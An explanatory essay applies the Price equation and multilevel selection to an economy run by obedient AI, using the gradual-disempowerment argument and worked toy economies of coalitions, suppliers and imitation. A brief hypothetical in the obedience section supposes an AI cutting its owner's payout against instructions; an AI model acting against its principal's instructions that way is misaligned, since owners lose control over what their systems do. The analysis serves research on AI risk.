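# The Price equation and multilevel selection among owners and firms that use AI

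## The question and the Price equation

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part that comes from some members growing faster than others and a part that comes from the members themselves changing. Biologists mostly apply it to genes and organisms, but the algebra doesn't depend on biology. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) lists uses in epidemiology, community ecology and cosmology. One of the equation's earliest uses concerned multilevel selection, in which the members of a group compete with one another while whole groups also compete.

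The same sorting can happen in an economy where AI does much of the work. Suppose that every AI system is obedient, meaning that it does what its owner intends, whatever that is. Researchers often call such systems "intent-aligned". The owner, also called the principal, is the person or body whose instructions the system follows, and may be a private citizen, a firm or a government. Much of the research on AI risk is about systems that do not obey. But owners differ in what they want, and some aims bring in resources faster than others. An owner who puts all spare output into more data centres will, other things being equal, outgrow one who spends it on people. Control over resources could then drift away from human purposes even if every system obeyed. The question is whether this would happen, and at what level competition would do the sorting (single owners, firms, methods that firms copy,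 alliances or states).

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could. In their account, the economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. All three also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody is steering. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep those citizens productive, while one funded by oil has less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI profits to resemble the oil state. Once AI does most jobs better or more cheaply, these systems stop needing people, and people lose much of their ability to steer them, since people without wages buy little and a strike has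 no effect on an employer with no human staff. Firms and officials who insist on human involvement lose ground to those who don't. The loss of influence also spreads between systems. Companies that grow rich on automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it, and citizens who depend on state support lose the influence over the state that their taxes once gave them. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to stay alive. All this may happen while every AI system follows its instructions exactly, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

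Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving everybody a faithful AI to bargain and speak up on their behalf won't be enough, although Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates among the measures worth developing. If individuals get AI representatives, corporations and states will get them too, and theirs will be stronger because they can pay for more computation. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its human lawyers, but would have poorer odds using a cheap model against an expensive one running at full capacity. Corporations also lose information today because they have to spread their thinking over many people, and AI would remove this handicap, which individuals never had. Even if the AIs were equally strong, a corporation's many copies would all work toward one goal, while citizens' AIs would each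 serve a different citizen's goals. Kulveit still wants people to have personal AIs, because they help at the margin, but his best guess is that the counterweight has to be something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens.

Neither text offers measurements to support these arguments. Kulveit admits that a theory of how unequal reasoning power affects bargains is missing, and reports that experiments with bargaining AIs were cut back almost to nothing for lack of money. AI could also help citizens coordinate, since AIs with some values in common might strike deals on their behalf far faster than the citizens could. But the central claim, that those who hold out lose ground to those who don't, can be stated precisely in terms of traits and growth rates. Suppose that the average firm employs half as many people per unit of output as it did ten years ago. Firms with few employees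 may have outgrown the rest, or every firm may have shed staff at the same pace, with none gaining on another. The average is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes some algebra. The difference matters for policy because a rule that stops automated firms from outgrowing the others would help only in the first case.

### From a weighted average to the Price equation

Number the owners 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let i stand for any one of them. At the start of a period owner i holds a share qᵢ of all resources, so the shares add up to 1. Let zᵢ be the owner's trait, which can be anything that one can express as a number, such as productivity or the fraction of output that goes to people. The average trait, with each owner counting in proportion to its resources, is

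Z = Σ qᵢzᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all owners". During the period owner i's resources grow by a factor wᵢ, its fitness. An owner who goes from 100 to 150 has a fitness of 1.5, and one who loses everything has a fitness of 0. The average fitness

W = Σ qᵢwᵢ

is the growth factor of all resources taken together.

At the end of the period, owner i's share has become

qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / W

so an owner gains share only by growing faster than the whole. The owner's trait may have moved as well, from zᵢ to zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Putting the new shares and the new traits into the formula for a weighted average gives the new average, Z′:

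Z′ = Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) = (1/W) Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)

Now multiply by W and subtract WZ from both sides. With ΔZ for the change in the average, Z′ − Z, this leaves

WΔZ = [Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − WZ] + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The square bracket holds the average of the product of fitness and trait, minus the product of their averages. That is the definition of the covariance of w and z. The sum after it is the average of w times Δz. Writing E for an average that uses the starting shares as weights, one gets the Price equation:

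**WΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)**

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) applies the same steps to any population in which one can trace each member at the end back to a member at the start.

Cov(w, z) is the selection term. It is positive when owners with more of the trait tend to grow faster, negative when they tend to grow more slowly, and zero when all owners have the same trait or grow at the same rate. E(wΔz), the transmission term, is the average change within the owners themselves, with more weight on those who grew more. Frank stresses that it includes all change not due to selection. This covers learning, imitation, error, inheritance and accidents such as a lightning strike.

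An example with two owners shows how the equation works. The trait is the share of AI output that an owner passes on to people, as pay, gifts or consumption, instead of putting it into more machines. Both owners have perfectly obedient AI. Owner A wants to pass on 60% and owner B 20%. During the year, B's holdings grow by half and A's stay level. A notices the difference and by the end of the year decides to pass on only 50%.

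| | Resources at start | Resources at end | Fitness w | Trait z at start | Trait at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Owner B | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Together | 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The average falls from 0.40 to 0.32, a change of −0.08, so WΔZ is 1.25 × −0.08 = −0.10. For the selection term, the average of w times z is ½(1.0 × 0.6) + ½(1.5 × 0.2) = 0.45, and W times Z is 1.25 × 0.40 = 0.50, so the covariance is −0.05. For the transmission term, only A's z changed, which gives ½ × 1.0 × (−0.1) = −0.05. The two terms add up to −0.10, which matches WΔZ. Dividing each term by W gives −0.04, so half of the fall came from B outgrowing A and half from the drop in A's z.

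If A had stayed at 60%, the average would still have fallen, to 0.36, without anyone changing their aims or losing anything. If each unit of resources yields one unit of output, the amount that reaches people would even have risen, from 80 to 90. Selection can occur without losers or a shortage, as in the example in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share rises. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the example with A at 60% is relative disempowerment, in which people keep or increase their wealth while their part in economic decisions shrinks. They reserve "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs, which a fall in Z alone can't establish.

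The equation is exact because it is an identity, a rearrangement of definitions, and biologists dispute how much an identity can explain. Frank points out that one can start from a theory of why owners grow and work out the change, or start from records of the change and work out the fitnesses. With records alone, w measures how much an owner's holdings grew, whatever the cause. If B's holdings grew because of a lucky find and not because B spent little on people, the covariance is still −0.05. The equation also covers only a single period, and using it to predict the next requires further assumptions about how fitness will depend on the trait. Finally, every owner at the end must trace back to one at the start. A firm founded from nothing halfway through has no ancestor, so it requires an extra term, which the biologist Benjamin Kerr and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later supplied.

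George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, at Bell Laboratories and at IBM, derived the equation after turning to evolutionary theory at the Galton Laboratory in London. *Selection and Covariance*, a two-page note (Price 1970), gives the covariance term for the frequency of a gene, along with a longer version that has a remainder for biased inheritance. When inheritance is fair, the remainder is zero apart from chance. Price was surprised that nobody seemed to have noticed so simple a relation, although Frank recounts that the geneticists Robertson and Li had published similar formulas a few years before. Price also gave an example from outside genetics. If a student's chance of passing a course varies with IQ, and IQs stay the same during the course, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If IQs change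 during the course, the longer version is needed. In a second paper, in 1972, Price put the equation in general form and applied it to groups. An even more general account remained unpublished until Frank found the manuscript among the papers of the biologist W. D. Hamilton and had it printed in 1995.

### Groups inside the equation

Nothing in the derivation requires an owner to be a single thing. Let k stand for a group of owners, say an alliance of firms, with a share qₖ of all resources, an average trait Zₖ and a growth factor Wₖ. With groups in the place of owners the equation reads

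WΔZ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + E(WₖΔZₖ)

The transmission term now contains ΔZₖ, the change in each group's own average. But a group is a small population, and its average changes for the same reasons as any other: some members outgrow others, and members change. So the Price equation holds inside each group as well,

WₖΔZₖ = Covₖ(w, z) + Eₖ(wΔz)

where the subscript k means that the covariance and the average run over the members of group k only. Substituting this into the line for groups gives

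**WΔZ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + E[Covₖ(w, z)] + E(wΔz)**

Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) is between-group selection, which measures whether groups with more of the trait grow faster. E[Covₖ(w, z)] is within-group selection, which measures whether, on average, members with more of the trait grow faster than others in their group. The remaining term is the change in the members themselves. One can repeat the substitution for each level, from departments to firms, alliances and states.

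The two selection terms can have opposite signs, and in nature they sometimes do. Lewontin describes a mutant in the fungus *Aspergillus* that is inherited through the cell's fluid rather than its chromosomes. In a fungus that carries both types, the mutant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a fungus left with only mutant particles dies. Both types persist because the mutant gains within each fungus but loses between fungi. For much of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that the good of the group would win in such conflicts. Gardner concludes that the equation gives no reason in advance to expect either term to dominate, so one has to measure them.

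Kulveit and colleagues apply the same idea to culture, without the equation. Harmful customs and ideologies can spread within a community, but communities that they damaged badly enough tended to lose to others in competition, and the customs disappeared with them. In the notation above, the between-group term counteracted the within-group term. This happened because customs and ideologies needed living, functioning people to carry them. If AI systems can carry and spread them instead, a custom may ruin its human community and still survive. This is a conjecture about the sizes of the two terms, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate neither.

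Frank notes that the group labels in the Price equation need not match any actual structure. If one sorted owners by the first letter of their names, the between-group term would usually differ from zero. So a large between-group term does not show by itself that groups compete as groups. One also needs an independent idea of what is competing and what gets passed on.

### What competes and what gets copied

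According to Gardner, a covariance needs four ingredients to count as selection: a unit of selection (here the owner), an arena in which the units compete (the economy), a character under selection (the trait z) and a target of selection (the fitness w, here growth in resources). Changing any of them changes the question. If the units were people and the target were votes, the selection term for the same society could have the opposite sign.

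Lewontin set three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must differ, their differences must be associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and the offspring of successful parents must tend to succeed too. He left the mechanism of inheritance open, naming culture as one possibility. He held that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to ecosystems. In the same article, he noted that there was plenty of theory about selection above and below the level of the individual, but almost no direct confirmation of it.

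Owners meet the conditions even though they mostly persist and grow instead of having offspring. The algebra allows for this. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (2025) defines an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so staying alive counts as much as leaving one descendant. A firm that survives the year therefore counts as its own descendant, and heritability depends on whether it behaves the same way next year.

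Frank gives a rearranged form of the equation in which, under mild assumptions, the conditions appear as three factors of the selection term:

(slope of fitness on trait) × (variance of the trait) × (slope of later trait on earlier trait)

If any of these factors is zero, so is their product. For owners A and B, the slope of fitness on the trait is −1.25, the variance is 0.04, and the slope of the later trait on the earlier is 0.75, because the gap between the two owners has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.3. The product is −0.0375, or −0.03 after division by W. This version therefore attributes 0.03 of the fall of 0.08 to selection and 0.05 to the owners' own changes, while the standard version attributes 0.04 to each. Both versions are correct, and Frank thinks one should keep both and use whichever suits the problem. But a statement like "half the change is selection" holds only for a stated form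 of the equation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) also separates four questions that "unit of selection" has been used for: what competes, what gets copied, who benefits in the long run, and what acquires adaptations. The philosopher David Hull defined terms for the first two in 1980. A replicator, the thing that gets copied, passes on its structure directly when it is copied. An interactor, the thing that competes, meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure determines which replicators get copied more. When wolves chase a herd of deer, a fast deer is an interactor and the genes that make it fast are replicators.

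A firm and its routines make a similar pair. If a parcel company finds a better way to plan its delivery rounds, the company is the interactor, because it wins contracts, borrows money and can go bankrupt as a whole. The planning routine is the replicator, because each new depot copies it from the old ones. As long as the routine spreads only because the company grows, counting companies gives much the same result as counting copies of the routine. But if a rival hires away two planners and adopts the routine, the two counts classify the same event differently. When we count companies, the rival has changed its trait, which belongs in the transmission term, but when we count copies of the routine, a new copy has displaced a copy of an older routine, which is selection. If the routine is an AI configuration, meaning a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, copying it may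 take minutes, and the two counts could differ greatly.

Who benefits in the long run is a further question. The parcel company may win as an interactor, and its routine as a replicator, while its drivers, customers and shareholders end up no better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common mistake in this area is to infer that because things at some level compete as wholes, they must also be acquiring adaptations at that level.

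### Where obedience enters

None of the works above places obedience in the Price equation. The reading that follows is new here and rests on the definitions alone.

Let aᵢ be the value of the trait that owner i wants, and suppose that each owner starts the period with what it wants, so that zᵢ = aᵢ. During the period the owner may come to want something else, after learning from experience, imitating a rival, changing its management or leaving its fortune to an heir with other ideas. Call that change Δaᵢ. The AI may also carry out the owner's wishes badly, by accident or design, and leave the trait some distance eᵢ from where the owner wants it. Then

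Δzᵢ = Δaᵢ + eᵢ

and the transmission term splits in the same way, into E(wΔa) and E(we). Perfect obedience makes eᵢ zero for every owner, so E(we) disappears and the equation becomes

**WΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔa)**

Obedience removes one part of the transmission term, but the part due to owners changing their own aims remains. The selection term also remains, because having each AI serve its owner does not make all aims equally good for gathering resources.

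In the example, A's trait fell from 0.6 to 0.5 because A changed its mind, so the average would have fallen to 0.32 even if every AI had followed its instructions. If A's AI had instead cut the share for people against A's instructions, an obedient AI would have prevented the cut, and the average would have fallen only to 0.36. B's faster growth lowered the average by 0.04 in either case.

Obedience can also change the size of the selection term through w. An unreliable AI wastes some of its owner's resources and weakens the link between what the owner wants and how fast the owner grows. A reliable one may strengthen that link. If B's AI had been wasting a fifth of B's gains, perfect obedience would have let B outgrow A by more. The size of this effect is an empirical question, but there is no reason to expect it to favour owners who spend on people.

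The selection term shrinks if owners become more alike or if their differences stop affecting growth. A law requiring every owner to pass on at least 40% of output would make owners more alike, and a tax on fast growers could reduce the effect of their differences on growth. This is one way to understand why Kulveit turns to the state. Owners can also offset selection by changing their aims. If B decided to pass on about 27% of output instead of 20%, and A stayed at 60%, the average would remain at 0.40, and an obedient AI would carry out B's decision at once. But B would then have less to invest the following year and would fall behind any third owner that had not done the same.

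## One small economy counted by owner, coalition and AI supplier

In this fictional economy, eight owners each hold one unit of capital and have perfectly obedient AI. They belong to two coalitions of four. The members of a coalition share software, so a weakness in one member's systems exposes the other three to attack. Some owners practise restraint, which here means setting aside part of their AI capacity to find and repair such weaknesses. Every member of the coalition benefits from the repairs, but only the restrained owners give up capacity to make them. The trait value z is 1 for a restrained owner and 0 for an unrestrained one. Coalition A has three restrained owners, and coalition B has one.

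In one period an owner's capital grows by the factor

w = 1 − 0.2z + 1.2p

where p is the restrained share of the capital in the owner's coalition. Restraint costs an owner 0.2 of growth. Belonging to a fully restrained coalition adds 1.2.

| | Owners | Growth factor w | Capital at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, restrained | 3 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| A, unrestrained | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B, restrained | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
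| B, unrestrained | 3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Together | 8 | 1.5 (average) | 12.0 |

In both coalitions, unrestrained owners grow faster than restrained ones, so the restrained owners' share of capital falls from 0.75 to 0.729 in A and from 0.25 to 0.22 in B. But their share of the whole economy's capital rises from 0.50 to 0.517, because A, where restrained owners hold most of the capital, grows from 4 units to 7, while B grows only from 4 to 5.

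The Price equation for groups measures the two effects. The coalitions' growth factors are 1.75 and 1.25 and their average traits are 0.75 and 0.25, so the between-group term is +0.0625. The covariance of growth and restraint is −0.0375 inside each coalition, so the within-group term is also −0.0375. The transmission term is zero because no owner has changed its behaviour. The terms add up to +0.025, and dividing by the average growth factor of 1.5 gives the rise of 0.017.

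Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Their standard example is graduate admission to the University of California at Berkeley, where women had a much lower admission rate than men overall, but not within individual departments, because women had applied more often to departments that admitted few people of either sex. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson have compared group selection to the Berkeley case. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, calls the analogy poor. Women's applications did not make those departments hard to get into, whereas a group of altruists does well because its members are altruists. Coalition A likewise grows quickly because its members repair the shared software. If A instead grew quickly because it had cheap electricity, and the restrained owners were there by luck, the table could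 look the same, but restraint would have done nothing for A's growth. Gardner calls a change produced this way a class effect and removes it by comparing only units that are alike in everything except the trait.

### When the gain between coalitions outweighs the loss within them

Write the growth rule more generally as w = constant − cz + bp, with c for the cost of restraint and b for the benefit of a fully restrained coalition. A coalition's average growth then rises with its restrained share at the rate b − c. The between-group term is (b − c) times the variance of restraint between coalitions, and the within-group term is −c times the average variance inside them. Their sum is positive when

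**b × r > c**

where r is the part of the total variance in restraint that lies between coalitions. In the example the variance between coalitions is 0.0625 and the total variance 0.25, so r is 0.25. The left side is 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3, which exceeds the cost of 0.2.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives. In that rule, r is relatedness, c is the fitness the helper loses and b is the fitness the recipient gains. Gardner derives the rule by splitting the selection term into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its social partners' trait. He derives group selection by splitting the same term into between-group and within-group parts. He thinks the long dispute over whether kin selection or group selection explains altruism had little substance. In either version, it is enough that restrained capital is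 found mostly alongside other restrained capital, so the owners of coalition A need not be related in any ordinary sense.

Such clustering need not last. The Price equation covers a single period, but the growth rule lets us run the economy forward, with the same owners staying in the same coalitions:

| Periods completed | Restrained share in A | Restrained share in B | Restrained share overall | A's share of all capital | r |
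|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.220 | 0.517 | 58% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.681 | 0.166 | 0.547 | 74% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.121 | 0.555 | 86% | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.570 | 0.085 | 0.534 | 93% | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.506 | 0.059 | 0.489 | 96% | 0.03 |

The overall share peaks near 0.555 in period five, then falls, and by the end of period nine it is lower than at the start. Restraint gains share only while r exceeds c/b, which is one sixth, and r drops below that level after period five because A has absorbed most of the capital. With so little capital left in B, A's faster growth adds little to the overall share, while A's unrestrained member keeps gaining on the other three. Anyone who observed only the first five periods would conclude that competition between coalitions protects restraint.

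Two changes to the rules would prevent the decline. One is to stop competition within coalitions. If each coalition pooled its gains and gave every member the same growth factor, the within-group term would be zero. The overall share would reach 0.542 after one period and approach 0.75 as A took over. Gardner shows that natural selection reliably raises the fitness of groups only when there is no selection within them, for example because the members are clones or because something suppresses competition among them.

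The other is to keep re-forming the coalitions. Suppose that a large number of owners with equal holdings were shuffled at random into new coalitions of four every period. Chance alone would make some coalitions more restrained than others, and r would average one quarter each time, so restraint would keep gaining. With random coalitions of n members, r is 1/n, and the gain disappears at n = 6. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) reports a similar limit in an experiment on bacteria that destroy themselves to the benefit of others. When the population was divided into very small subgroups, most contained only one type of cell, and the between-group term outweighed the within-group losses. The two terms were equal at a mean population size of about 1.5 per subgroup, close to what the experimenters observed. Self-destruction is a far greater loss than the 0.2 of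 growth that a restrained owner gives up here, so it needs much stronger clustering.

In the example, an owner with a quarter of its coalition's capital grows faster if it becomes restrained. Restraint takes 0.2 off its growth factor but raises p by 0.25, which adds 0.3. If the unrestrained owner in A switched, its growth factor would rise from 1.9 to 2.0, but its three partners would gain 0.3 each and it would lose its lead over them. It would therefore choose restraint if it wanted as much capital as possible, but not if it wanted to stay ahead of its partners. In a coalition of seven or more equal members, restraint would lower an owner's own growth.

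### The same owners sorted by AI supplier

Every owner in the economy also rents its AI from one of two suppliers. Supplier X serves two restrained owners and the unrestrained owner from coalition A, along with one unrestrained owner from B. Supplier Y serves the remaining four. Nobody's growth depends on the supplier, so grouping the owners by supplier instead of coalition leaves the capital at the end of the period unchanged.

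| Grouping | Growth factors of the groups | Restrained share at start | Between-group term | Within-group term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | A 1.75, B 1.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | +0.0625 | −0.0375 | +0.025 |
| Supplier | X 1.65, Y 1.35 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

X's customers grow by 65% and Y's by 35%, but the between-supplier term is zero because both suppliers start with the same proportion of restrained customers. A faster-growing group changes the average only if it differs from the other group in the trait. The within-group term changes sign when the same eight owners, over the same period, are grouped by supplier instead of coalition. Restrained owners grow more slowly than unrestrained ones within each coalition, but faster on average among each supplier's customers, because more of the restrained owners belong to coalition A.

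Both rows are arithmetically correct, so choosing between them requires knowing what an owner's growth depends on. If the restrained owner in B swaps places with a restrained owner in A, the make-up of both coalitions stays the same, but the owner who moves to A now grows by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.1. If two owners swap suppliers, nobody's growth changes. We know this because the growth rule in this economy includes coalitions but not suppliers. In a real economy, we would have to learn it from experiments or from owners who had changed coalitions or suppliers.

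*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies of group selection, draws the same conclusion for biology. The between-group and within-group terms do not determine the level at which causes operate. That level depends on the process that produced the differences in growth.

### When owners copy one another

So far no owner has switched between restrained and unrestrained behavior. Suppose that at the end of the first period the restrained owners in A notice that their unrestrained partner has grown by a factor of 1.9 and they by only 1.7, so they switch a quarter of their capital to unrestrained use. Of A's 5.1 restrained units, 1.275 become unrestrained, and the overall restrained share ends at 0.410 instead of 0.517.

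The selection terms stay at +0.0625 and −0.0375 because growth came before the imitation. The new transmission term is the average of w times Δz over all eight owners, ⅜ × 1.7 × (−0.25) = −0.159. Adding this to the selection terms' sum of +0.025 gives −0.134, and dividing by 1.5 gives the fall of 0.090. A modest amount of copying outweighed the whole effect of competition between the coalitions. Copying was also a poor decision for the three owners who did it, since the partner they imitated does well because the others are restrained. If one of the three gave up restraint entirely at the start of a period, p would drop to 0.5 and that owner's growth factor would fall from 1.7 to 1.6.

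As with the parcel company's planning routine, the split depends on what we count. When we count by strategy instead of by owner, 4 units of restraint become 4.925, 4 units of unrestraint become 7.075, and the entire −0.134 is selection against restraint. Imitation does not fit easily into the standard equation, which requires each item at the end to have a single parent, because the converted capital comes from one owner and its new strategy from another. Borgstede's *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* relaxes that requirement by giving every link between an earlier and a later item a weight, so that a person can be partly the source of another's behaviour and partly a follower of it. Somebody has to supply the weights, however, and Borgstede concedes that measuring how much one person influences another will often be difficult.

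### Contextual analysis

Even when the grouping is sensible, the between-group term has the weakness that it can be nonzero when coalition membership has no effect on anyone's growth. Without the shared benefit, w = 1 − 0.2z, so a restrained owner's growth factor is 0.8 and an unrestrained owner's is 1.0, whatever coalition they belong to. Coalition A still grows more slowly than B, by 0.85 against 0.95, only because it contains more restrained owners. The between-group term is therefore −0.0125.

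Contextual analysis avoids this. It is a regression that estimates how an owner's growth depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. Social scientists used it first, and the biologists Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth brought it into the study of evolution in 1987. Writing β₁ for the effect of the owner's own trait and β₂ for the effect of the coalition's average p, the selection term becomes

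Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(p, z)

In the original example, β₁ is −0.2 and β₂ is 1.2. The individual part is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05 and the group part is 1.2 × 0.0625 = +0.075, so the sum is +0.025, as before. Without the shared benefit, β₂ is zero, and so is the group part.

Contextual analysis gives the odder answer under what biologists call soft selection. Suppose an authority allots each coalition the same amount of electricity, so that both grow by exactly 1.5, and members compete for their coalition's allotment. An unrestrained owner still outgrows a restrained one in its own coalition by 0.2. Neither coalition can outgrow the other, so the between-group term of the Price equation is zero. But a restrained owner in A faces a smaller share of unrestrained rivals than one in B, and so grows by 1.45 instead of 1.35. Contextual analysis records this difference as a positive group effect.

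| Situation | Price: between | Price: within | Contextual: individual | Contextual: group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefit | +0.0625 | −0.0375 | −0.05 | +0.075 | +0.025 |
| No shared benefit | −0.0125 | −0.0375 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Equal allotments | 0 | −0.0375 | −0.05 | +0.0125 | −0.0375 |

The philosopher Samir Okasha worked through these choices in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Okasha treats contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation, since the two attribute an individual's success to different causes. Frank rejects the contrast, arguing that the z in the Price equation is a placeholder that need not be read as the only cause of fitness, and that a regression with further causes is a natural extension of the equation. Gardner objects that contextual analysis always measures the success or failure of individuals, so it does not measure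 group selection in any traditional sense. The case of equal allotments supports Gardner, because the analysis finds a group effect in a contest that no group can win, while the case without a shared benefit supports Okasha. A policymaker needs the between-group term to learn which coalition will end up with the capital, and the regression to learn whether joining a coalition changes an owner's prospects.

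Contextual analysis also leaves open whether an owner counts as part of its own surroundings. If we replace p with m, the average restraint of the other three members, the same growth rule becomes w = 1 + 0.1z + 0.9m. The individual effect is now positive because it includes what an owner gets back from its own repairs. In the example, restrained and unrestrained owners have equally restrained partners on average, so the individual part is +0.025 and the group part is zero. With p, the group benefit seemed to outweigh a disadvantage to the individual, but with m, the whole change comes from restraint increasing an owner's own growth.

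### Two meanings of group selection

"Group selection" can mean that groups affect how fast their members' resources grow, or that some groups leave more successor groups than others. Damuth and Heisler separated the two in 1988, and Okasha's book popularized the labels "multilevel selection 1" and "multilevel selection 2". The analysis so far is of the first kind, since it defined a coalition's fitness as the growth of its members' capital and counted every unit of capital once in the average. In the second kind, a coalition's fitness is the number of coalitions that descend from it, and each coalition counts once, however rich it is.

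If the eight owners' two coalitions, A and B, both stay whole, the average restrained share across coalitions falls from 0.50 to 0.474, because the share falls within each one. Weighted by capital, the average rises to 0.517. If A splits into two coalitions with the same mix of members, two coalitions have a share of 0.729 and one has 0.22, so the average across coalitions is 0.559. If B splits this way instead, the average is 0.390. No capital changes hands in any of these cases. Whether A splits may depend on a quarrel, a court order or administrative convenience, but the number of coalitions matters a lot if they vote as units in some larger body.

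Okasha illustrates the difference with two groups that each produce twelve offspring. One group's offspring form four groups of three, and the other's form three groups of four. The parent groups are equally successful if we count individuals, but the first is more successful if we count groups. Gardner proposes to avoid this choice by measuring success as the expected genetic contribution to the distant future. A group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so how the offspring are grouped doesn't matter. Cancer cells multiply inside a body, but their lineages usually end when the body dies, so by this measure their spread is not selection. The exceptions are the few cancers that pass from one animal to another, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils.

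Weighting coalitions by their capital achieves part of the same result in the example, giving 0.517 however A and B divide. The rest of the method is harder to apply to an economy. Biologists can calculate long-run contributions because genes are inherited in a known way, but nobody knows how much of the capital of the distant future will descend from coalition A, or which of its members are growing in a way that will ruin both the coalition and themselves. Some traits, such as an inspection scheme, also belong to a coalition and to none of its members. Gardner handles group traits by giving each individual a genetic score for them, as cattle breeders give a bull a score for milk yield, but owners have no genes on which to base such a score.

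Biologists still use both meanings. Martins and Nomura found 56 studies that were mainly about what competes. In 25 of them, groups were the setting in which individuals succeed or fail; in another 25, the groups themselves persisted or multiplied; and 6 combined the two.

### The dispute over what an identity can explain

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has argued for two decades that biologists expect too much of the Price equation. In 2012, he and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help a team decide how to play. The biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield took up the criticism, adding that people who use the equation can mistakenly believe they have built a model when they have only rewritten their data.

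Frank notes that he called the equation a mathematical tautology himself in 1995. Much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in another form, and the question is whether the new form helps. The equation can't solve any problem that other methods can't, but he thinks it made group selection intelligible when the subject was very confused. Gardner replies to the football joke that a child who asks how to win does need to hear that the team with more goals wins, because that is the aim of the game. In the same way, the equation defines selection, which no model of a particular case can do, but it doesn't predict what will happen in any particular case.

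van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, moved the argument to new ground. He starts from the step, common in biology, of replacing the covariance by a regression of fitness on the trait. A straight line is only one possible regression. One can add the square of the trait, the trait of a partner, or the product of the two, and van Veelen proves that each choice leads to its own version of the Price equation. Every version is an identity and holds for any data whatever. Every version also gets the direction of selection right. So the fact that the usual version always holds is no reason to prefer it, because its rivals always hold too.

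To show what can go wrong, he simulated a population in which fitness depended only on the square of the trait, and fitted a straight line. The equation balanced exactly, but the line had a clear slope even though the trait had no linear effect in the simulation. We can recognise a wrong model of this kind when its coefficients change with the make-up of the population. Finding the right model, whose coefficients stay the same, is a task for ordinary statistics.

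We can test this on the eight owners. If we regress growth on an owner's own restraint alone, the slope is +0.10 in the first period, almost zero in the fifth and −0.05 in the sixth. Anyone who read that slope as the effect of restraint would think restraint had gone from helping growth to slowing it, though the growth rule never changed. If we add the coalition's average restraint to the regression, the coefficients are −0.2 for the owner's own restraint and 1.2 for the average in every period. By this standard, the coalition belongs in the account of why owners grow. A single period would not be enough to show this, because two coalitions provide only two values of p, and any other difference between A and B would fit equally well.

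If the benefit had depended on cooperation between restrained partners, for instance because an encrypted link protects only if both ends maintain it, the regression would need another term for the interaction. Hamilton's rule would then contain a second benefit with its own r. According to a reviewer of van Veelen's paper, most biologists who work on kin selection instead keep the short rule and redefine b and c as regression coefficients that vary with the population. The short rule then always holds, but b and c are no longer fixed properties of the behaviour.

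In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen says the result closes the debate. In the journal's own assessment, the analysis is convincing and the idea is not entirely new. Martins and Nomura found few biologists at either extreme. Of 68 studies that discussed whether kin selection and group selection are equivalent, 12 said without qualification that they are, and 3 denied it. The other 53 said it depends on the case, or that the mathematics is equivalent but the explanations are not. One person classified all the studies. The search ended in July 2025, too early to show whether van Veelen's paper has changed opinions.

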